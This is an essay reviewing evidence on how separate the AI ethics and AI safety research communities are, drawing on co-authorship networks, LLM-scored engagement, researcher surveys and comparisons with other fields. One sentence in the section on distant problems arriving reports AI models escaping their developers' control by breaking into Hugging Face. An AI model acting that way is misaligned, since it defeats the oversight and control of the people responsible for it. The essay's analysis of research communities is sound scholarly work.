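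The best split would then depend on how much each goal matters. With the same formulas, someone who thought A's goal ten times as important would put five people on A and one on B, while someone who thought B's goal ten times as important would put two on A and four on B. Each would want at least one person on the other side's problem, because extra people on the favoured project soon add very little. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whose priorities are right, which the formulas cannot determine.

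Different goals can even make communication more useful. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* presents a model in which scientists who value different things benefit from telling each other about every approach they discover, including those they reject, because an approach that fails for one may suit another. For instance, a safety team might find that a tool for examining an AI model's internal workings cannot detect deception, but the same tool might still show why a bank's software turned down a loan.

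The models also leave out the kind of misreading that critics of the near-term/long-term framing complain about, such as Etzioni answering a claim that Bostrom had not made. Zollman's simulated researchers always understand each other's results correctly. In his 2025 review, Zollman describes other models in which people trust those who already agree with them. In these models, people tend to form groups that trust their own members but have very little trust in each other, and the groups' beliefs then move apart.

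Contact does not always solve this. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a dispute between two theories of burning. In the older theory, a burning material releases a substance called phlogiston and should lose mass. In the newer one, it takes up oxygen and should gain mass. The simulated material gained mass, but only eight of the sixteen researchers in the simulation could observe this. The other eight could observe only how much gas it took up.

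When the two groups in the simulation shared only what they expected to see under each theory, the gas observers still favoured phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. AI ethics researchers mostly study systems in use, while many safety researchers test new models, so they too see different evidence. Debate may therefore do less good when each side only repeats its forecasts than when people explain what evidence changed their minds. Unlike the simulation, though, a dispute about values may have no correct answer.

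### How much contact separation still requires

The six researchers in the worked example could share an office and talk every day while using different methods. Kitcher's basic argument supports a variety of projects, but it supports separate institutions mainly where an unpopular project needs a critical mass of people.

Zollman's argument goes further, because in his simulations, seeing fewer results can help. But he recommends limiting information only "without making the network disconnected". In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two, and a discovery on one side could never have reached the other. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, Zollman (2012) used two more models to show that more contact can, but does not always, help a group reach both agreement and the truth.

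Anyone who defends separate communities on these grounds should therefore want some people to read both literatures, and researchers to publish failed approaches as well as successful ones. Defenders should also want the two communities to meet when new evidence bears on a question they share, such as whether a particular test of an AI system works. None of this requires joint papers, because the links in Zollman's networks represent seeing someone's results, which a researcher can do without writing with that person. A low rate of co-authorship between AI ethics and AI safety is therefore compatible with a useful division of labour, as long as each side reads the other's work.

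## How separate the two research communities are

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between AI ethics and AI safety by looking at who writes papers with whom, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether papers in one field discuss the other. Both pairs report a wide gap. The width they measured depends on how they labelled the papers, and whether it is unusual depends on how far apart any two fields normally are.

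### Who counts as a safety or an ethics researcher

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Four of these cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing (software that handles human language), and three specialise in ethics or safety, including AIES and FAccT. Roytburg and Miller kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of their keywords.

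The keywords matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the safety list matched 41% of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

To decide which side each paper belonged to, they went back to the keywords and calculated a score:

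$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety matches}}{\text{safety matches} + \text{ethics matches}}$$

A score of 1 means safety only, 0 means ethics only, and anything in between means a mix of the two. Authors get a score the same way, based on all their papers together.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
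| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The co-authorship network contains only the authors in the last row, and about half of them are mixed. If authors with two papers each picked their subjects at random, in the proportions of the first row, about $1 - 0.446^2 - 0.459^2 = 59\%$ of them would be mixed, and the share would be higher for people with more papers. The observed share is lower, so researchers do specialise, but many have worked with the vocabulary of both fields.

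Keyword labels can make the fields look closer together or further apart than they are. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a paper whose abstract mentions testing hiring software for gender bias counts as mixed, although few people would call it safety research. Two researchers who both want to stop chatbots from making false statements could be placed in different fields, because "truthfulness" is a safety keyword and "misinformation" is an ethics keyword. Nobody has measured which of these errors is larger. The language model also labeled each paper as ethics or safety based on its main topic, so repeating the analysis with those labels would be fairly easy.

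### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Among links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a link between the fields counts once in the total but counts against each field separately. The three percentages fit a network in which, out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join a researcher from each field. The overall share of links within a field is then 83 out of 100, while the share for safety is 47 out of 64 and the share for ethics is 36 out of 53.

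This arithmetic only works if everyone in the calculation is on one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but that can't be right. Someone whose papers match only safety keywords cannot have written a paper with someone whose papers match only ethics keywords, because the joint paper would count towards both scores. If every author were exclusive, no collaborations would cross the divide, yet 17 in 100 do. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to the side he or she leaned towards. The 83.1% therefore reflects people's leanings, and many of those people have published on both subjects.

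Given the sizes of the two sides, about 51% of links would join people on the same side by chance. The real figure is far higher, and Roytburg and Miller confirmed with their null models that the difference is statistically significant. However, shuffling the authors' labels is too easy a test, because two co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helps determine both their labels.

Comparing the real co-author network with a null model that shuffles authors' labels exaggerates people's preference for their own side, because a shared paper counts towards both co-authors' labels. Suppose every author has written three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and gets the label of the majority. Two authors who have never worked together will have the same label 50% of the time. This rises to 62.5% if they wrote one of their three papers together and 75% if they wrote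 two together, even though nobody in this example prefers co-authors from their own side. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this effect from the null model but not from the real network. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

### How the two groups connect

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many pass through the researchers with the most co-authors. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Chloe, a two-step path connects Ana to Chloe through Ben.

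| Share of safety–ethics paths that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The top 1% is only about 46 people, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. But shuffling the safety and ethics labels splits the same network into two arbitrary groups, and the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths between them. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, and only about five percentage points are related to the division between safety and ethics.

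Connections within AI safety also depend on a few people. In *What holds AI safety together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, social science PhD students mapped the network of people who wrote 200 safety papers. Fewer than 10% of them had more than one affiliation, such as a university and a company. Yet this small group made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the shortest path between two others in the network.

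Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as extremely fragile, because the top 1%'s share of the paths fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But it also fell to zero in both null models, and any network of this kind would be weakened by losing its busiest members. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5% still carried 50.8% of the paths, compared with 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% with rewired links. The rise in homophily from 83.1% to 90.7% after they removed the 400 best-connected authors is better evidence that these people matter. The busiest researchers apparently write across the divide more often than the rest.

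The lengths of the paths give a different picture of the gap:

| Pairs with a path of at most | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have a path to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers are fairly closely connected, but ethics researchers are so scattered that some of the apparent distance between the fields is distance within ethics. At seven steps, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

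In another comparison, which Roytburg and Miller emphasise, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs have a path of at most five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. This gap suggests some separation but probably overestimates it. The three real figures for five steps average only about 18.6% when weighted by the numbers of safety-only and ethics-only authors. The shuffled figure is higher, most likely because shuffling also gives safety and ethics labels to the mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and co-authors. If so, part of the gap exists because specialists in either field have fewer connections than other people.

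Roytburg and Miller published the final version of the paper in July 2026, with the same main figures. They treat all six years as one network, so their results cannot show whether the fields are moving apart or together. They also do not count citations, and they acknowledge that ideas may travel between people who never write together.

### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring whether ideas pass between the two communities. They compared the 1,775 AIES and FAccT papers with 1,780 safety papers taken from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on its engagement with the other field and, separately, on its integration of the two fields' ideas.

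For engagement, a paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, a paper that cites it in passing gets 2, and a paper that discusses its positions gets 3 or 4. To get a 3 for integration, a paper must argue explicitly that the two fields' concerns are connected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives these totals for their four modes:

| | Low integration | High integration |
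|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalized coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

(They could not find the full text of the other 19 papers.)

Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers, and ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational ones. About 40% of safety papers refer to AI ethics at least once, while only 25% of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Only 5.5% of the ethics papers that refer to safety reject its approach outright, but that is about six times the rate among safety papers that refer to ethics.

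Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's work by scoring 272 of the papers themselves. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The correction is important when one answer is very common. If two judges each call 90% of papers disengaged at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Judges who agree on 91% have therefore covered only half the distance between luck and perfect agreement, and their kappa is 0.5. (The kappa of 0.925 that Roytburg and Miller report for the human check of their own filter appears to lack this correction, since it is exactly 111 agreements out of 120.)

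At first, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's agreement with the model was mediocre, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores when persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures show that the two researchers could accept most of the model's scores after reading its explanations, not that they would have reached the same scores independently.

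They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classed as disengaged. Each mistake in that sample would stand for about 34 papers in the full collection, more than half the number classed as critical bridging. The true number of bridging papers could easily be 40 or 100, but only a much larger error would change the finding that the great majority of papers in both fields hardly discuss the other.

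### Why silence need not be refusal

A paper can count as disengaged even if its authors know the other field well. About 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers mention the other field but still count as disengaged because they don't discuss its positions.

Many disengaged papers also deal with the other field's subjects. A team might, for example, test whether jailbreaking makes a chatbot produce racist text, which combines a typical topic from each field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of risks and remedies for each field and used both lists to label every paper. The safety list accounted for 17% of the labels on disengaged ethics papers, and the ethics list accounted for 28% of the labels on disengaged safety papers.

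This also explains how half of the authors with several papers can be mixed while 95% of papers are disengaged. Researchers may publish on both sides of the divide more often than they discuss both sides in one paper. For example, someone can publish on biased translation software one year and on jailbreaking the next, without comparing the two fields in either paper.

### Values cross over more easily than engineering

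The papers that do discuss the other field concentrate on certain subjects. The table gives the share of papers in three of the modes that deal with each one:

| Subject | Critical bridging | Radical confrontation | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 30.5% | 31.3% | 9.9% |
| Training systems on human preferences | 25.4% | 37.5% | 10.1% |
| Robustness against attacks | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |

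None of the 59 bridging papers covered robustness, whereas about twelve would have if they had covered it as often as the disengaged papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that bridging papers also tended to cover most other technical subjects less often. Authors who bridge the two communities prefer to write about which values AI should serve and who should govern it.

Papers outside disengagement discuss discrimination or related harms as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42% to 50%, depending on the mode, compared with 35%), but they work on methods for making systems fairer less often (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). These differences are too small to be statistically significant on their own, given how many comparisons Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made.

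The scoring may explain part of the pattern. A philosopher who asks whose values a chatbot should follow will normally discuss earlier writing on the question. An engineer who makes face-recognition software both fairer and harder to fool may mention ethics only briefly in a paper mostly about experiments, and so get a low score for engagement. One of the two researchers also assigned all the subject labels, using only titles and abstracts, and nobody checked them independently.

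If the pattern is real, it casts some doubt on the view that shared technical problems will bring the fields together. Krakovna named robustness to deceptive inputs as one such problem. Either researchers are missing an opportunity there, or engineers from the two fields already use each other's methods and see no reason to mention it. Counting only the joint papers on robustness would help show which is true.

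### How far apart other fields are

Neither pair of authors applied their measures to any other two fields, so there is no direct way to tell whether 83% or 95% is unusual. Research on other subjects suggests that a good deal of separation is normal.

Co-authorship networks nearly always break up into small groups. In *The structure of segregation in co-authorship networks*, Jaramillo, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied computer science as a whole and found that the main network for 2010 had 407,532 researchers in 39,998 communities, an average of about ten each. Members of a laboratory usually write with each other and on similar subjects, so almost any division of computer science by subject would show people writing mostly with others on their own side of it.

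Fields can also ignore each other when they study the same thing. Linguistics and natural language processing both study language, but Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) found in *We are Who We Cite* that less than 8% of citations in natural language processing papers go to linguistics. About 82% go to computer science, up from 54% in 1990. Wahle and colleagues compared 23 broad fields and found that each favours its own work more than any other field does.

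The study of resilience, meaning the ability of a person, material or ecosystem to cope with disturbance, offers a closer comparison. Baggio, Brown and Hellebrandt (2015), in *Boundary object or bridging concept?*, wanted to know whether a shared word had connected the different fields that use it. They mapped the citations among 994 papers:

| Field | Share of the papers | Average share of a paper's citation links that stay in the field |
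|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40% | 72% |
| Social science | 21% | 51% |
| Ecology | 19% | 68% |
| Engineering | 5% | 39% |
| Social-ecological systems | 5% | 14% |

Baggio and colleagues could not assign the remaining papers to a field. The raw percentages are misleading, because a small field has few papers of its own to cite. They consider engineering the most isolated of the five fields. Its 39% makes it look open, but it has only 5% of the papers.

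Correcting for size with the same formula as kappa gives a score where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. Ecology scores about 0.60 and psychology 0.54, while social-ecological systems, a field created to combine disciplines, scores 0.09. The 83.1% for AI safety and AI ethics becomes about 0.66. The comparison is rough because the AI figure is based on joint papers and the others on citations. Citing a stranger takes much less effort than writing a paper with one, so joint papers would be expected to show more separation. The papers that co-authors share also push the AI figure up. On this evidence, the two AI fields are about as far apart as established disciplines that share a topic.

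Research on how societies cope with environmental change allows another comparison. Janssen, Schoon and colleagues (2006), in *Scholarly networks on resilience, vulnerability and adaptation*, collected 2,286 papers from three neighbouring fields, using keywords and citations to founding works. One can work out from their counts how many papers belong to both fields in each pair, and set the result beside the share of mixed papers that Roytburg and Miller found:

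| Pair of fields | Papers in both, as a share of papers in either |
|---|---|
| Resilience and adaptation | 4.7% |
| Resilience and vulnerability | 4.9% |
| AI safety and AI ethics | 9.5% |
| Vulnerability and adaptation | 19.4% |

By this measure, AI safety and AI ethics overlap more than resilience research does with vulnerability or adaptation research, but only about half as much as vulnerability and adaptation research overlap with each other. The keyword lists differ, so the exact order may not mean much. But different origins were enough to keep resilience and vulnerability research largely apart, without any public quarrel. Resilience research grew out of ecology and mathematics, while vulnerability research grew out of geography and the study of natural disasters.

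The environmental fields also moved closer while keeping their separate names. About 20% of the papers from the last five years of the study belonged to more than one field, compared with 15% over the whole period. Researchers still cited their own field more than they would have by chance, but the preference weakened after 1995. Janssen and colleagues could not say why, but they suspected that more complete abstracts in the database had made some of the overlap easier to find. *An Update on the Scholarly Networks on Resilience, Vulnerability, and Adaptation* added another 1,113 publications and still found an overlap in 2007.

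A better baseline would come from the same conferences and methods. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data, so other researchers could compare, for instance, privacy specialists with fairness specialists, both of whom most people would place in AI ethics. If those two groups were as far apart as safety and ethics researchers are, ordinary specialisation would be enough to explain the gap between safety and ethics.

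## What keeps the researchers apart

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" may cause the gap between AI ethics and AI safety, or they may only describe it. If researchers don't read the other field's papers because they think its subject belongs to a different period, dropping the labels would help. But the researchers may have separated because they trained in different departments and use different methods, and only later described the split as one between near-term and long-term work.

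The co-authorship figures fit both explanations. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", because the two fields' subjects overlap so much. But a map of joint papers doesn't record why other researchers never wrote one, so someone would have to ask them.

### A survey of 93 researchers

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They wanted to know why so few studies of AI's harms involve human subjects, meaning people whom researchers interview, survey or observe. The question bears on the divide because such studies are more common in AI ethics than in AI safety. Participants chose one of four areas as their main one:

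| Area | Examples given in the survey | Surveyed | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Testing models, AI safety and alignment, interpretability | 32 | 6 |
| Sociotechnical | Psychology, social science, empirical work on AI ethics and fairness | 26 | 5 |
| Governance | Policy, law, economics | 25 | 4 |
| Normative | Philosophy and ethical theory | 10 | 2 |

The examples put AI safety under "technical" and much of AI ethics under "sociotechnical", so a difference between those two groups could be due to discipline, field or both.

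Most participants came from the 2026 conference of IASEAI, the association for both safe and ethical AI. Bo and colleagues wrote to attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position, and found others through social media and searches for influential papers. People who attend a conference for both fields are probably more open than most researchers to the field that isn't their own, and 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one area. The interviewees had volunteered to talk further about human studies, so they probably had a higher opinion of such studies than their colleagues did. Only seven participants worked in industry, which produces much of the research on AI safety.

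Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines the least, significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers. The normative group was too small to test. Bo and colleagues think the differences between disciplines are larger than they measured, because the people most hostile to human studies were unlikely to take part. That is plausible, but only a survey of more typical researchers could confirm it.

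The survey also described four risks:

| | Already happening | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| **Less serious** | Programmers who rely on AI lose their skills | Languages die out because AI works best in English and a few others |
| **More serious** | Biased software affects decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring | AI with the wrong goals escapes human control and may cause extinction |

Participants rated the overall level of each risk, defined as likelihood times severity, and the ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines. If technical and sociotechnical researchers worked apart because one group feared extinction and the other feared bias, their ratings should have differed. With about 30 people in each group, though, the survey could only detect fairly large differences. Participants could also rate both dangers highly without saying which should get money first.

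Governance researchers rated the risks as about half a point closer in time than technical and sociotechnical researchers did. But the technical and sociotechnical groups, which most resemble safety and ethics researchers, gave very similar answers (averages of 2.02 and 2.12). In this sample, these two groups do not seem to disagree much about how serious the risks are or how soon they will arrive.

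### Methods, money and supervisors

Participants then rated how much various obstacles had kept them from doing human studies, on a scale that runs from 0 for no effect to 4 for a large one. Lack of time came first, with an average of 2.6, and lack of money second, with 2.3. The table compares the technical and sociotechnical groups on some of the other obstacles as well as money:

| Obstacle | Technical | Sociotechnical |
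|---|---|---|
| Lack of money | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Unsure how to do such a study | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Prefer to use existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| Difficulty getting ethical approval | 1.6 | 0.67 |

Disciplines differed significantly only on the last three. Sociotechnical researchers are as short of money and participants as technical ones, but they know how to run the studies.

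These are obstacles to a kind of research, and Bo and colleagues did not ask what stops people from working with the other field. Both groups lack money, so funding alone cannot explain the separation, but working with the other field can be expensive. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000. A technical researcher who joins a project with human subjects takes on costs, and often months of recruiting, that an automated test would avoid.

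Some technical researchers also distrust methods that rely on human participants. One thought that evidence from interviews might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained that an "obsession with scaling" makes it hard to persuade people that they can learn a lot from ten participants. Some of the distrust has a reasonable basis, however. Interviewees from several disciplines said that existing human studies are often badly designed, and one pointed out that companies update their models too often for researchers to test every version on people.

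Supervisors and colleagues can keep researchers within one discipline. A doctoral student said that their supervisor only wanted to improve test scores and achieve AGI, so the student was adding other topics to a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would take her less seriously and see such work as "'woman' research". Worries about careers averaged only 0.93 in the survey, so such pressure may be severe for a few people but uncommon.

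Several interviewees thought the two fields wanted much the same things. One from the normative group said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and had found it hard to meet experts on how people use AI. Bo and colleagues conclude that a lack of access to knowledge and people separates safety from ethics, rather than disagreement about what matters. This goes further than their evidence. Someone who refuses on principle to work with AI safety would probably not have gone to the conference, and the survey had no detailed questions about political views, so the study cannot rule out that conflicts over ideology and funding keep other researchers away.

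Participants were glad that IASEAI offered a conference for several disciplines but felt that it leaned towards safety. A governance researcher explained that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher said that the opportunities to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller praise the association but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The sociotechnical researcher had, however, seen grant reviewers begin to make room for research on AI's social effects.

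### Why distant risks may need different methods

One of Bo and colleagues' results supports the view that time matters. For each of the four risks, participants rated how useful they found several methods, some with human subjects and some without. Bo and colleagues then estimated what affects the preference for human studies, meaning the difference between the two kinds of rating:

$$\text{preference} = 0.74 - 0.38\,L - 0.33\,F - 0.32\,T - 0.24\,G$$

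$L$ is 1 for a less serious risk, $F$ for a future risk, $T$ for a technical researcher and $G$ for a governance researcher; otherwise each is 0. (The last effect was not statistically significant.) For the two serious risks, this gives:

| | Biased decisions (present) | Extinction (future) |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical researcher | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Technical researcher | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The preference for human studies is weaker when a risk lies further in the future, and the drop is about as large as the difference between sociotechnical and technical researchers. If people choose methods partly by how distant a problem seems, researchers who see their subjects as near-term and those who see theirs as long-term could end up with little use for each other's skills.

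A simpler explanation, though, is that researchers may turn to proofs and simulations for distant risks because they have less to observe, whatever they call those risks. They can interview people whom biased software has rejected, but they have no case of human extinction to study. The result also rests on only two present and two future risks, each with its own list of methods. For biased decisions, one proposed human study would test whether making software more transparent helps judges decide fairly. For extinction, one would interview teams that had deployed powerful systems. Participants may have been judging those particular proposals. To isolate the effect of the label, a study would have to describe the same risk as near-term to some researchers and long-term to others.

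### Does talk of extinction put engineers off?

Many engineers work on making AI reliable without thinking about human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that presenting AI safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude such people from the field. They add that it could also mislead the public about what safety researchers do, and lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures in general.

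To find out what the research covers, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from eleven influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Others studied attacks on AI systems, or robots and other agents that try dangerous actions while they learn. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy.

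The review shows that much of the research that can reasonably be called AI safety deals with ordinary failures. It does not show that talk about extinction kept anyone away from the field, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied papers and did not ask engineers. The yearly number of these papers rose steadily from 2016, while public alarm about superintelligence was growing, so any effect the alarm had was not enough to stop the work.

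The search may have produced some of the variety. A statistician's paper on making software handle mislabelled photographs could easily match "robust" and "machine learning", even if the statistician never felt part of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only papers that gave a clear need for safe AI as a motive, but "safe" can mean little more than "accurate". They also left out web forums and most preprints, where researchers discuss existential risk more often.

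A field's name could still keep researchers apart without changing what they study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who find no consensus on what belongs to AI safety, cite Paul Trowler's point that disciplines exist through everyday activities such as attending conferences and writing together. An engineer who thinks "AI safety" means preventing extinction may not submit a paper to a safety workshop, and so may never meet people there who work on the same problems.

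Talk of extinction can also attract people. Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that it usefully focuses attention and funding, and replies that it does harm when it crowds out other research or reduces public trust in AI policy. Nobody has measured whether such talk draws more researchers into safety than it puts off.

Even if the argument is right, it is mainly about extremity, one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, rather than time. An engineer who finds predictions of extinction far-fetched would probably dislike them as much if they were dated 2030 as 2080. Talking less about extinction might therefore persuade such engineers to collaborate, but using clearer words for time would not.

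### What happened as distant problems arrived

If distance in time keeps the two fields apart, they should draw closer as long-term problems become current. Some of these problems have now arrived. In 2020, the prospect of AI escaping its developers' control or doing research to create better AI still seemed distant. OpenAI's models escaped when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That November, four non-profits filed a suit asking a court to stop AI from independently doing research to create better AI.

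Both events are too recent to have had much effect on published research. But AI had been advancing quickly for years beforehand, so one can check whether the fields were already moving closer together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included such a check in their 2026 study of about 3,500 papers. They used a program that turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two papers with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

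$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two papers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared every ethics paper with every safety paper from the same year and found that the average similarity rose over time. They also compared each year's papers with the average embedding of the other field as a whole. Safety papers moved towards the ethics average, but ethics papers did not move towards the safety average in the same way.

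The rise is what one would expect if distance in time had kept the fields apart. It is more surprising that safety researchers moved towards ethics rather than the reverse. Ethics researchers mostly study present harms, so one would expect them to move towards safety when a distant danger becomes a present one. Safety researchers may have moved because they now had systems with millions of users to study, and so more reason to study effects on people. In that case, the passage of time brought the fields together by changing what researchers could observe, without people having to stop sorting problems into near-term and long-term.

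Several other things changed in the same years:

- **Writing tools.** Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that authors who use AI to help them write may have made papers in both fields sound more alike.
- **Subject matter.** Many researchers in both fields turned to large language models. Two papers about chatbots will share a good deal of vocabulary even if their authors have never heard of each other.
- **The collection of papers.** Part of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety collection comes from a database search that ended in 2023, so the mix of sources probably differs between earlier and later years.
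- **The size of the safety field.** The growth in safety's share of conference papers that Silva and Oduro measured amounts to an increase from about 35 papers in 2020 to about 1,290 in 2025.

On those figures, roughly 59% of the safety papers from the six years appeared in 2025. Many of the researchers who wrote them must have been new to the field and had no part in the 2016 quarrel. If old hostility were the main thing keeping safety and ethics researchers apart, so many newcomers should have weakened it.

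The two fields still study different things. Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics papers bring up direct harm to society but only 11% of safety papers do, and that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements. The sorting exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because each paper had to go into a single category, and one that dealt mainly with social harm would usually have counted as ethics. But a large difference remained after AI had become a mass product. The 11% comes to about 240 papers over six years, and even if all of them had appeared in 2025, they would be less than a fifth of that year's safety papers.

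Similar wording is also weaker evidence than joint work that the fields are growing closer. Nobody has published a yearly measure of how often safety and ethics researchers write together, so the fields could have come to share a vocabulary without their members working together any more than before.

### Comparing the possible causes

Suppose one researcher runs automated tests to see whether people can trick today's chatbots, a second interviews job applicants whom software has rejected, and a third uses mathematics to study whether a superhuman machine would let people switch it off. If time frame keeps researchers apart, the chatbot tester should be more likely to write papers with the interviewer than with the mathematician, since the tester and the interviewer both study present systems. If method keeps them apart, the reverse should hold, since the tester and the mathematician both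 do technical work.

Roytburg and Miller would count the chatbot tester and the mathematician as safety researchers and the interviewer as an ethics researcher. Their finding that 83.1% of co-authorship links are between researchers on the same side therefore doesn't show whether method or time horizon keeps researchers apart. Other researchers could sort the same conference papers by method and by time horizon to see which better predicts co-authorship.

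The evidence so far suggests that differences in method and training keep researchers apart more than differences in time horizon do. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical and sociotechnical researchers gave similar answers about how serious and how close the four risks were, but they differed in the methods they preferred and how often they collaborated. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers almost never use methods that involve the people affected by AI, while ethics papers rarely use some of safety's most specialised tools for examining a model's internals. This holds even where both fields study the same problem, such as how to explain a system's decisions.

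Some researchers refuse outright to cooperate, probably more because of conflicts over values and power than because of differences in method. Émile Torres, for example, understands AI safety well and still rejects it. But such refusals rarely appear in research papers, so they may explain less of the everyday distance between the fields than one would think from the public quarrels.

How far off a danger is can also divide researchers by shaping their methods. When a danger has not yet occurred, researchers have no victims to interview, so they use mathematics and simulations. They then hire people with those skills, publish where such people publish, and train students to do the same. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the split between ethics and safety "often a proxy" for the tension between present harms and long-term risks, but they also ask whether some of the tension comes from the disciplines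 each field draws on.

The remedy depends on which cause matters more. If researchers misunderstand each other's work because of the labels, Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to define those labels should help. If training and cost are the main obstacles, Bo and colleagues' proposals look more promising: joint supervision of doctoral students, paid exchanges between research groups, and grants large enough to cover studies with human subjects. A university could try these without asking anyone to stop using the words "near-term" and "long-term".

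## Whether topics went unstudied because of the split

Some topics could go unstudied because they fit neither near-term nor long-term research, even though methods and training may divide researchers more than time horizons do. Prunkl and Whittlestone raised this worry in 2020, and enough time has passed to check it.

### What a critic would have to prove

A topic supports the claim that the split hides neglected topics only if it is important, little studied even under other names, and overlooked because it fits neither group. The last condition is the hardest to prove. For example, nobody has data on how police cameras will affect politics over the next 50 years, and no grant lasts long enough to collect it. Researchers might well avoid that topic even if AI research had never been divided into near-term and long-term.

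The fairest check is to compare a neglected topic with an equally difficult one that clearly belongs to either near-term or long-term research. If researchers study the second topic much more, the split is a plausible cause of the neglect. If they rarely study either, difficulty is probably enough to explain it.

### The gap that researchers described in 2019 and 2020

Critics named three neglected areas: the lasting effects of systems already in use, effects 5 to 15 years ahead, and systems of intermediate ability. The most detailed early account was *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), by Parson, Re and other law scholars at the University of California, Los Angeles. They sorted most writing on AI's effects into two clusters, a larger one on current problems such as biased software and liability for accidents, and a smaller one on existential risk. They saw "a wide gap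 receiving less attention" between the two.

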